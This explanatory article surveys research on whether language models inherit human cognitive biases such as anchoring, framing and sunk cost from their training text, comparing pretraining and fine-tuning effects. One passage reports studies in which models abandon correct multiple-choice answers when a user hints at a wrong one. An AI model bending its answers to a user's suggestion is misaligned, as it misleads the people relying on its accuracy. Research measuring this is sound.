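# Whether AI agents inherit human cognitive biases from their training text

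## What a cognitive bias is and how one is measured in a language model

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard of rationality. For example, a hiker who overestimates distances whenever there is haze has a bias, but one whose errors follow no pattern is just inaccurate. Psychologists have described more than 180 such biases in people.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that people wrote, and many of them make errors that resemble human ones. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of instances. An obvious explanation is that the models learned the errors from the text. If so, changing the training text is part of the remedy, and anyone who gives a model a budget or a research task should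 expect roughly the failings of a human employee. If the errors have some other source, they may occur where human errors do not, and human psychology will be a poor guide to them. The cause of hallucination, the production of plausible statements that are false or unsupported, is similarly uncertain. A model may lack the fact, or it may have acquired a habit of answering regardless.

### Four biases in people

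The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman traced many biases to heuristics in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Heuristics are rules of thumb that work well most of the time and fail in predictable ways. Tversky and Kahneman compared them to the way people judge an object's distance partly by how sharp it looks. This is usually sensible, but it leads people to overestimate distances in poor visibility, because objects look less sharp.

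Anchoring occurs when an initial number pulls a later estimate toward it. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked them whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who started from 10 and 45% among those who started from 65, even though they had seen the number come from a wheel and should have given it no weight. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

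A framing effect occurs when people choose differently only because the options are described differently. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this version, 72% of students chose the certain option. A second group read the same outcomes described as deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme, and only 22% chose it. In both versions, each programme has an expected value (the average outcome, weighted by probability) of 200 survivors. The standard of rationality here is consistency, which means a preference should not reverse when only the wording changes.

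The sunk cost bias is the tendency to let money or effort that cannot be recovered influence a decision, when only future costs and benefits should count. For example, someone with a fever might go to a concert because the ticket was expensive, but would have stayed home if it had been a gift. Management researchers study a closely related behavior called escalation of commitment, which means continuing with a failing course of action.

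Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, or give more credit to, evidence that fits an existing belief. The psychologist Peter Wason devised a test related to it. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the participant must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one face has an even number on the other. The correct choices are A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people turn A and 4, although nothing behind the 4 could break the rule.

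### How a model learns, and what makes it an agent

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text from what came before it. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the word that actually came next more probable. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on hundreds of billions of words. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer, or with another question, as in an exam paper.

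A language model is trained to predict text, whether the judgement in it is sound or poor. If people's written estimates drift towards whatever number they have just read, a model that predicts their writing well will reproduce the drift.

Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller set of examples or rewards. One kind, instruction tuning, uses requests paired with suitable responses to teach the model to do what a user asks. Developers often add training on human feedback, in which people compare answers and the training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. Human judgement therefore affects the model through these comparisons as well as through the text it first learned from.

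An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as searching, clicking or betting, and receives the result of each. In a simple setup, a program puts the task into the prompt, the model writes an action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes its next action. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, used this method to give the model repeated choices between two options with uncertain payoffs, adding its responses and the feedback to the prompt.

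That loop matters for the study of bias because an agent's earlier choices become part of its input. To test for the sunk cost bias in a single question, the experimenter has to describe a past investment. An agent that has lost half its money over ten bets already has a record of its actual losses in its prompt before the eleventh.

### Two prompts, one difference

Researchers can rarely identify a bias from a single answer. If a model playing a manager allocates 60% of a resource to a project, for example, there is no correct percentage to compare that with. Researchers therefore ask twice, using two prompts that differ only in the element meant to cause the bias. The treatment prompt includes this element and the control prompt omits it. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, usually on a scale from -1 to 1.

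The largest collection of such pairs in wide use comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). In one of its anchoring items, reproduced in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), the model plays a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company who must allocate part of the testing equipment to a new protocol. The control prompt includes the question "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?" The treatment prompt adds "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" before that question. Both offer the same eleven options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The model answers the prompts in separate calls, so neither answer can influence the other.

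In most of their tests Malberg and colleagues turn the two answers into a score with a simple formula:

score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ is the control answer and a₂ the treatment answer. The experimenter sets k to 1 or −1 so that a positive score means a shift in the direction of the human bias. An anchor of 74% should raise a low allocation, so k is −1 here. The answers in the following table are invented to show the arithmetic.

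| Control answer | Treatment answer | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | +20 percentage points | 0.33 |
| 40% | 40% | none | 0 |
| 40% | 30% | −10 percentage points | −0.25 |
| 10% | 30% | +20 percentage points | 0.67 |

The first and last rows show the same change in percentage points, but the last score is twice as large because the formula divides by the larger of the two answers. A score of 0.33 therefore does not mean that the anchor moved the answer by 33 points.

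The simple formula also gives a misleading score when the control answer is above the anchor. In another invented pair, the answer is 90% without the anchor and 80% with it. The answer has moved towards the anchor of 74%, as anchoring predicts, but the formula with k at −1 gives −0.11. Malberg and colleagues also define a general form, which replaces each answer with its distance from a reference value. With 74 as the reference and k at 1, the distances are 16 and 6, and the score is (16 − 6) / 16, or about 0.63. Because the two forms can give scores that differ in sign as well as size, scores are comparable only when they come from the same form.

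When a test offers two options, Itzhak and colleagues measure the bias by subtracting the share of control answers that pick a given option from the share of treatment answers that pick it. The same subtraction gives 72% minus 22%, or 50 percentage points (0.50), for Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

A single pair of answers is weak evidence of bias. Malberg and colleagues included a chooser that picked options at random, and its scores on individual pairs averaged 0.54 in absolute value but about zero when the signs were kept. A real bias has to show up in the signed average over many pairs, so the collection holds 1,000 pairs for each of 30 biases, made from 200 management scenarios with five variants each. The mean anchoring score across 20 models was 0.39.

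Other biases are harder to test with two prompts. For confirmation bias, both prompts link the model to a proposal and list arguments against it, and the treatment prompt adds that the model has already decided. The model then reports how many of the arguments are relevant. For escalation of commitment, both prompts describe a past decision and evidence that it was wrong, then ask how far the model intends to change it. One prompt attributes the decision to the model and the other to someone else. This test varies responsibility for the decision but not the amount already spent, so a score of zero would not rule out a sunk cost bias.

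The anchoring item also has a weakness. Tversky and Kahneman's participants could see that their number came from a wheel, but the imaginary manager hears 74% from an unnamed questioner who might have a reason for mentioning it. A sensible person could treat the figure as a hint about what is normal, so some movement towards 74% may be reasonable inference. Describing the number as random would make it clearer whether such movement is bias.

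### The inheritance claim and its rivals

Serious psychological testing of language models began in 2022. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) found that GPT-3 shifted its predictions towards anchors and changed its responses depending on how a question was framed. Binz and Schulz gave the same model 12 classic problems from psychology. It solved six and made common human errors on the other six. However, *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reported no anchoring effect in GPT-3.

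The inheritance claim is that a model's biases come from patterns in the human-written text it was trained on. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CogBias* that human writing is full of biased reasoning, and that a model that learns the statistics of that writing may acquire the reasoning shortcuts along with the language. There are four rival explanations.

- Fine-tuning creates the bias, through the example responses or the preferences of the people who rate answers.
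- Word and fact frequencies create it, because a model leans towards whatever occurred often in training, as when Jones and Steinhardt asked a code-writing model to square a sum and it summed the squares.
- The order of items in the prompt creates it, a real possibility given that the three models Huang and colleagues tested picked the first option on opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, against 36.8% by chance.
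- The model recites textbook experiments, having met the famous problems and their usual answers during training.

Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 Wason's card problem. It correctly chose A and 7 when the cards appeared in the usual order, but chose A and K when they were listed as 4, 7, A and K. A system that had worked out which cards could break the rule would have given the same answer both times. The correct answer to the standard version therefore gives little evidence of reasoning, since GPT-3 may have recited it or responded to the order of the cards. For the same reason, a human-like error on a standard version gives little evidence of a human-like bias.

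The design of the anchoring item rules out some of these rival explanations better than others. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of their tests, so a preference for the first option does not always shift the results in the same direction. Their management scenarios are also less familiar than the United Nations question, although the form of the item, a comparison with a number followed by an estimate, is still recognisable. Frequency is harder to exclude. The subtraction removes a general preference for round figures such as 50%, because that preference affects both prompts. But text that mentions one percentage often mentions a similar one soon afterwards, and only the treatment prompt contains 74%, so a model could be repeating that regularity without any writer having made an error of judgement. Rewording the prompt cannot test the fine-tuning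 explanation, which requires comparing models at different stages of training.

### Same error, same process, human text as cause

The claim that a model "has" a human bias combines three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Whether a model makes the same error as people is a question about its behaviour. A positive anchoring score means that the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's. The match is stronger if the shift is also similar in size and depends on the same conditions. Tversky and Kahneman found, for example, that paying people for accuracy did not remove the effect. Ideally, people and the model would answer the same items. Averages can hide large differences, since a model that copies the anchor in a third of cases and ignores it in the rest may have the same mean as one that always shifts slightly towards it.

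A language model that makes the same error as people may not make it by the same process. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. They supported this with a task in which the experimenter supplied no anchor. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512; the correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers, ran out of time and extrapolated from the result. A language model's answer might move towards 74% without any such adjustment, for example because the number's presence in the prompt raises the probability of nearby numbers. Huang and colleagues note that outputs alone cannot show whether a bias reflects a stable feature of a model's computation or a superficial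 sensitivity to wording. To tell these apart, researchers have to look inside the model or find conditions under which the two would produce different answers.

Even a perfect match between human and model behaviour would not show that the model acquired its bias from human text. Two systems can develop the same error separately, particularly if the error is a low-effort solution to a common problem. Some rival explanations also involve human text. A model that recites Wason's experiment learned it from a person who was writing about a bias, perhaps to warn readers against it. A model that follows word frequencies learned them from writers who may each have judged well. Inheritance in the sense that matters here requires that biased judgements in the text produce the biased judgements in the model.

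The most direct test would pretrain the same model on different bodies of text, fine-tune each copy identically, and compare their bias scores. Itzhak and colleagues judged this too expensive to be realistic. Instead, they swapped the fine-tuning data between existing models and found that the biases depended mostly on the pretrained model.

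## Where the biases come from: swapping fine-tuning data between models

The swap experiment followed an earlier result that seemed to suggest the biases came from instruction tuning. In *Instructed to Bias* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues compared pretrained models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models and found that the tuned versions were usually more biased.

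It covered three biases. The decoy effect occurs when an option that nobody should want changes the choice between two others. A buyer might prefer a $130 phone to a better one at $350, then switch to the $350 phone when a third phone is added that is plainly a worse deal than the $350 one. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure outcome over a gamble with a higher expected value. Offered a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000, people tend to choose the chance of $4,000. Offered $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, they tend to take the $3,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, but its true conclusion makes it look valid.

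After tuning, the certainty score rose from 0.00 to 0.67 in GPT-3, from 0.03 to 0.29 in Mistral and from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5, though the T5 rise was not statistically significant. Belief bias rose in all three families. The decoy results were less consistent. T5's score rose from −0.15 to 0.20 when the decoy favoured the cheaper product, but fell from 0.02 to −0.18 when it favoured the more expensive one, because the tuned model already chose the more expensive product almost every time and a decoy could not raise that rate further.

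Itzhak and colleagues left open whether tuning had taught the models human errors, and some of their results gave reason for caution about that explanation. In the decoy test, pretrained GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, regardless of the prices. A model that ignores the prices cannot show a decoy effect, so its low score does not indicate good judgement. When the researchers gave pretrained Mistral a few unrelated questions with answers to demonstrate the format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the level of the tuned version. The other pretrained models' scores stayed low.

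*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) examined this format problem with a different kind of bias. It took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly, added a cue towards a wrong option, such as a user's remark "I think the answer is B", and counted how often the model switched. In chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, pretrained models seemed to switch rarely. But four of the six answered almost no questions correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers to switch from. In plain text the pretrained models switched often, and tuning lowered the rate in four of the six families and raised it in at most one. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, made it switch in chat format at least as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples. The tendency existed before tuning,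 and tuning made it visible in chat format.

By contrast, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that pretrained models almost never followed such cues, and that the rate at which OLMo-2 followed them rose from 5.3% to 57.7% with the first stage of fine-tuning. A difference in prompt format might explain the conflict between these results, but that is a guess. Tuning also does not always add bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites a finding by Hagendorff and colleagues that intuitive errors present in earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

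### The two-by-two design

The swap avoids comparing pretrained models with tuned ones. Itzhak and colleagues, in 2025, compared tuned models only with each other.

The experiment started from two pretrained models, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and the 11-billion-parameter T5-11B from Google. Both have public training data and recipes, and the fine-tuned versions their developers released have contrasting biases. On belief bias for valid arguments, for instance, the released OLMo scored −0.32 and the released T5 scored 0.50. The developers had fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and an assistant, and T5 on Flan, which recasts more than 1,000 language-processing tasks as single questions with answers. Because the released models differ in both pretraining and fine-tuning, either could explain the contrast.

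To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, the researchers tuned each pretrained model on each dataset. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new parameters. To save computing time, they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, a method that leaves the pretrained parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller added set. They then tested the 12 resulting models for 32 biases, which were the 30 in Malberg and colleagues' collection plus the certainty effect and belief bias. If the fine-tuning data creates the biases, the models tuned on Flan should show similar biases whichever pretrained model they started from. If the pretrained model matters more, the models built on OLMo should show similar biases whatever their fine-tuning.

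The seed affected the results considerably. Three runs of OLMo fine-tuned on Tulu-2, differing only in seed, scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. A single fine-tuning run can therefore mislead us about where a model's bias comes from, and the earlier comparisons of one pretrained model with one tuned version were open to the same error.

Averaging over the seeds recovered part of the released models' pattern of biases. Across the biases, the averages correlated with the released models' scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5 (1 would be a perfect linear match and 0 no linear relation), which means the two sets of scores share about 24% and 35% of their variation. The direction of bias in the majority of seeds matched that of the released model in 63% of cases for OLMo and 60% for T5. These matches are moderate for models that were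 supposed to be copies, which limits how precisely the rest of the experiment's results apply to the originals.

The following table gives averages over three seeds for four of the 32 biases.

| Bias | OLMo on Tulu-2 | OLMo on Flan | T5 on Tulu-2 | T5 on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Hindsight bias | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
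| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Belief bias and hindsight bias (seeing past events as more predictable than they were) follow the pretrained model and hardly change with the fine-tuning data. Loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) follows the fine-tuning data instead. It is positive after Tulu-2 and slightly negative after Flan, whichever pretrained model is used. Pretraining is a less certain explanation for framing, because the large gap in the table does not appear in the released models, where T5 scored 0.44 and OLMo 0.35.

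### How strong the grouping is

To judge all 32 biases together, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a list of 32 numbers, which fixes a point in a space of 32 dimensions. Two models with similar biases lie close together. The researchers then divided the models into two groups, first by pretrained model and then by fine-tuning data, and measured how well each division fitted the distances. Their main measure was the silhouette score, which for a single model is:

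s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's average distance to the other members of its own group, and b is its average distance to the members of the other group. If a is 1 and b is 2, the model scores 0.5. The score for a division is the average over all models. It approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, is near 0 when models are about equally close to both groups, and is negative when they are closer to the other group than to their own.

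| Division of the models | Silhouette, 32 scores per model | Silhouette, 6,000 scores per model |
|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The right-hand column uses a separate score for each of 200 scenarios in 30 of the biases. An algorithm that searched for two natural groups, without information about how the models were trained, scored 0.104 and 0.052, no better than the division by pretrained model. The researchers also shuffled the group labels 100 times to estimate what scores chance would produce. The division by pretrained model scored better than at least 95% of the shuffles in both columns. The division by fine-tuning data did so only in the right-hand column, which suggests that fine-tuning has a real but smaller effect.

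The silhouette score of 0.104 is low, since the maximum is 1. Measured across 32 scores per model, the average distance was 1.183 between models built on the same pretrained model and 1.327 between models built on different ones, so sharing a pretrained model made two models only slightly more alike. The average distance was 1.235 between models with the same fine-tuning data and 1.282 between models with different data. "Mainly from pretraining" therefore means only that pretraining had the larger of two modest effects. Some of the looseness of the clusters must come from differences between random seeds, which would lower the silhouette score even if pretraining fully determined each model's underlying tendencies.

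Another doubt is that LoRA on a reduced dataset may change a model less than full fine-tuning does, and so leave more of the pretrained model's behaviour in place. A repeat with other models partly addresses this. It used six models that independent groups had already fully fine-tuned from Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B, on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a set of conversations that users had with ChatGPT. The silhouette was again highest when the models were grouped by pretrained model (0.096), lower when grouped by fine-tuning data (0.014) and lowest when grouped at random (−0.001). But six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible division would come up by chance one time in ten.

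### What "pretraining" includes

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites the swap experiment as evidence that models inherit biases from pretraining data, in which human language reflects cognitive errors. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because it varied the pretrained model as a whole and never the pretraining text alone.

OLMo and T5 learned from different collections of text, but they also differ in size, training task and architecture, which is the arrangement of computations inside the model. T5 learned mostly by filling gaps in passages, and OLMo by predicting the next word. T5 has one part that reads the whole input in both directions and another that writes the answer, while OLMo processes everything from left to right. Any of these differences could make the two models respond differently to the same management scenario. The survey lists architecture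 as a separate cause of bias, since a model in which each word can draw only on earlier words may favour certain positions in a list whatever it has read. Llama2 and Mistral are much closer to each other in design, so this objection is weaker for the repeat experiment that used them, but their developers did not publish the pretraining text, so nobody can check how it differed.

Clustering is also limited because it detects only differences between models. If both collections of text are full of people who keep spending on failing projects because of what they have already spent, and both models pick up the habit equally, their sunk cost scores will be the same and won't help separate the groups. The inheritance claim is largely about errors common to nearly all human writing, which should produce biases that models share. The swap can help explain why OLMo and T5 have different biases, but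 it is much less useful for explaining why both show framing effects.

### Errors that follow from predicting likely text

One rival account also places the cause in pretraining, but does not require the writers of the training text to be biased. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that a language model should be understood through the problem that shaped it, just as a seed-storing bird's memory makes sense given its need to find its seeds again. They divide that problem into the training task (usually next-word prediction, or "autoregression"), the training text and the architecture. They predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter.

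The reasoning uses Bayes' rule. When a model looks for the most probable output given an input, the probability it is maximising is proportional to a product:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well the input fits a candidate output, and the second measures how common that output is as text in general. In a task with exactly one correct answer, such as decoding a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every wrong candidate, so the second should make no difference. But a model's estimate of the first factor is never perfect, so several candidates keep some probability, and more common text has an advantage.

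A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded such a cipher with 51% accuracy when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. The size of the shift mattered too. People in online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with that shift as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer in internet text, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The pattern also held for reversing a list of words, which GPT-4 did with 97% accuracy when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not.

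A person who can shift letters by 13 can also shift them by 12, so GPT-4's decoding errors are not copies of human ones. Accurate training text is enough to produce them if some kinds of text are more common than others. If decision biases arise in the same way, removing every badly reasoned passage from the training text would leave them largely intact.

McCoy and colleagues did not test anchoring, framing or sunk costs, so their work shows that this route exists but not that decision biases arise through it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted an anchor when they were confident and moved towards it when they were unsure, whether or not they were accurate. This fits the prediction account reasonably well if anchors matter most when several answers are still plausible. But uncertain people may well lean on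 anchors too. A sharper test would use questions on which the typical human error is an unlikely piece of text, because the inheritance claim and the prediction account would then imply different answers.

Later training reduces the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. o1 did far better than the earlier models on rare versions of tasks, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to produce more hidden reasoning text before an unlikely answer. Both papers tested systems that are now old, so the accuracies are weak evidence about current models.

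### Changing the text itself

A direct but expensive test would be to pretrain copies of one model on different text, keeping the amount of text, the architecture and the training task the same. One copy would learn from an ordinary collection. For a second, experimenters would find passages in which people let sunk costs sway them and rewrite these so that the writer reasons soundly, changing the vocabulary as little as possible. For a control copy, they would rewrite the passages just as extensively but leave the faulty reasoning in place. They could also train a copy without any textbook accounts of the sunk cost bias, to test whether the model is reciting them. Every version would need several seeds and the same fine-tuning. If models inherit the bias from faulty reasoning in their training text, the copy trained on sound reasoning should have a lower sunk cost score than the control.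 If the two scored alike, word frequencies, the training task or the architecture would be more likely explanations.

No such experiment on decision biases seems to exist yet. The closest large study concerns social stereotypes. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 25 one-billion-parameter models that differ only in their pretraining text. The tests pair a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling Italians lazy, with an opposite version calling them diligent. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no preference.

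Changing the training text changed the scores, though not in a simple way. On one benchmark, a model trained on a collection called Dolma scored 60.97%, one trained on another called DCLM scored 61.92%, and one trained on a mixture with three quarters DCLM scored 63.49%, higher than either alone. Removing Reddit text from the training data brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. All 25 collections were mostly ordinary human text, and presumably all of them contained stereotypes, so the small differences in scores do not show that human text is unimportant.

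Yahia and colleagues also followed models through training, using more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive points in training). In a small OLMo 2 model, most of the rise in stereotyping came within the first 7% of pretraining, as basic language ability developed, and fine-tuning changed the overall level only a little. They also searched samples of the models' training text for the words in the test sentences. The model tended to prefer a stereotyped sentence more strongly when its stereotyped pair of words occurred together unusually often in the training text. This correlation was absent at the start of training and present from step 2,000 onwards.

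That is good evidence of a link between particular text and a particular bias, but it may not apply to errors of judgement. A stereotype can consist of an association between two words, which a next-word predictor will learn directly. The sunk cost bias involves the effect of a past expense on a present choice, which an association between two words can't represent.

In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) used no human prose. They trained a model of about 10 million parameters on a million computer-generated sums of the kind used to calculate expected values, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. In one version, the probabilities and amounts were spread evenly. In another, they followed real-life frequencies, taken from English probability phrases and payments from British bank accounts. Two further versions removed the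 answers and scrambled the plus and minus signs.

The researchers then used the model's internal representations to predict how people had chosen between gambles. On a set of about 13,000 problems, the version trained on realistic numbers accounted for 70.8% of the variation in human choices. Scrambling the realistic sums lowered this to 61.4%. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model of risky choice, accounted for 51.5%, and the untrained small model accounted for 21.0%. The representations in the version trained on realistic numbers also had human-like distortions, with losses weighted about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, compared with roughly 2.25 times in classic studies of people. The versions trained on evenly spread or scrambled numbers had fewer such distortions.

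So a pattern resembling loss aversion can develop in a model that has never read a sentence. People's spending habits shaped the numbers in its training data, but their errors about gambles were not included. The result is greatly limited by the fact that the model made no choices of its own. Zhu and colleagues used human data to fit a statistical formula that predicted people's choices from the model's representations. The experiment shows that a model can develop human-like representations of value without biased prose, but it doesn't show how much biased prose contributes in a model that has read billions of pages.

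Some of those pages describe biases in order to warn against them. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested whether such descriptions could produce bias. GPT-4o was given abstracts of research on loss aversion and then offered a series of coin-toss bets. With no abstract, it weighted losses about 1.09 times as heavily as gains. This factor rose to 1.79 after an abstract reporting strong loss aversion in people, a factor of 1.96, and was 1.04 after an abstract reporting almost none. The effect was in the same direction but much smaller for the model Qwen, whose factor was 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second. In a separate test with invented findings, changing the reported number of participants from 43 to 10,583 made no significant difference to the models.

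The prompt in the abstract test told the models to answer using only the information provided, so GPT-4o may have been following instructions when it bet like the people in the abstract. Reading a paper in a prompt also differs from learning from it in pretraining, where it is one document among billions. The fourth copy in the experiment outlined above, trained without accounts of the bias, would show whether reading such accounts in pretraining also leads a model to show the bias.

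## Classic economics and psychology experiments repeated on language models

Psychologists and economists have asked people the same few dozen questions for half a century, and these questions are easy to give to a language model. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 16 of them to 12 models. Newer and larger models gave more humanlike answers to questions about preferences but more rational answers to questions about beliefs.

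Six of the 16 questions concern preferences, meaning what someone wants, including how much risk or delay they will accept. The other ten concern beliefs, meaning what someone takes to be true or probable. Economists judge preferences by expected utility theory, in which a person assigns a value to each possible level of final wealth, multiplies each value by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. They judge beliefs by Bayes' rule.

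Bini and colleagues tested 12 models, three each from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama families. The three were a large model (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3 70B), a smaller one of about the same generation, and an older one. All 12 appeared between 2022 and 2024 and are far behind current models. Each model answered every question 100 times. The researchers classed an answer as rational if it met the economists' standard, as human-like if it broke the standard in the way most people do, and otherwise as "other".

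### A preference question and a belief question

One of the preference questions, from Kahneman and Tversky, has two scenarios. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between a 50% chance of winning another $1,000 and a guaranteed $500. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a guaranteed loss of $500. In both scenarios, the gamble leaves you with a total of $1,000 or $2,000 at equal odds, and the guaranteed option leaves you with $1,500.

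Most people take the certain option in the first scenario and the gamble in the second, so they take a risk to avoid a loss but not to make a gain. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 of their answers. Llama 3 70B chose the certain option in both scenarios in all 100 of its answers, the only pattern the researchers classed as rational.

One of the belief questions describes two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asks which recorded more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. The answer is the small hospital, because the share of boys varies more in small samples, but people commonly answer that the numbers were about the same. At the small hospital, such a day needs at least 10 boys out of 15, which has a probability of 15.1%, so it happens on about 55 days a year. At the large one it needs at least 28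 out of 45, which has a probability of 6.8%, so it happens on about 25. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the small hospital every time, and Llama 3 70B did so 88% of the time.

The following table counts the questions on which more than half of a model's answers fell into the given class.

| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
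| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Among the older models, Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to only two belief questions. Across the four model families, a large newer model was 27 percentage points more likely than an older one to give a human-like answer about preferences, and 41 points more likely to give a rational answer about beliefs.

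The effect of size is less certain. Large models were 33 percentage points less likely than small ones to answer preference questions rationally. They were also 22 points more likely to give human-like answers, but that difference was not statistically significant. The comparison also treats GPT-4o as the small version of GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4 and scores slightly higher on a standard test of knowledge.

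Part of the split may come from how the questions are designed. In at least three of the six preference questions, the rational response is to make the same choice in two scenarios. A weak model that always picks the second option would pass some of these by accident, just as pretrained GPT-3 seemed free of the decoy effect because it ignored the prices. Most belief questions have a single correct answer, so such a habit is less likely to succeed. Some of the apparent decline in rational preferences could therefore come from newer models starting to respond to the content of the scenarios.

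### Have the models seen the questions before?

All 16 questions come from published research, and some appear in introductory psychology textbooks. A model could give the right answer because the explanation was in its training text.

Three of the belief questions depend on the fact that larger samples are more reliable, so together they give a rough check of whether a model applies that principle consistently. The hospital question is the best known. Another is whether a post office that registers 25 men a day or one that registers 100 will more often record an average height of six feet or more. Llama 3 70B got the hospital question right 88% of the time but the post office question wrong every time. GPT-4 answered both correctly, but failed all 100 times on a question about guessing the majority colour in an urn, where 15 draws from a large urn are better than 9 from a small one. These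 results are consistent with the models recognising the more famous versions, although the urn question may simply be harder, since the sizes of the urns are a distraction.

Anchoring is a clearer case. Bini and colleagues used the wheel-of-fortune question about African countries in the United Nations, and the wheel had no effect on any of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 100 answers. But the same model had an anchoring score of 0.41 on the management scenarios of Malberg and colleagues, which GPT-4o wrote for that test. A model that has learned the UN percentage doesn't need to estimate it, but there is no answer to look up for how much of a budget an imaginary manager should allocate. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* had avoided the problem of learned answers by asking GPT-3 to complete a line of code with the length of a string of characters, after showing it unrelated numbers.

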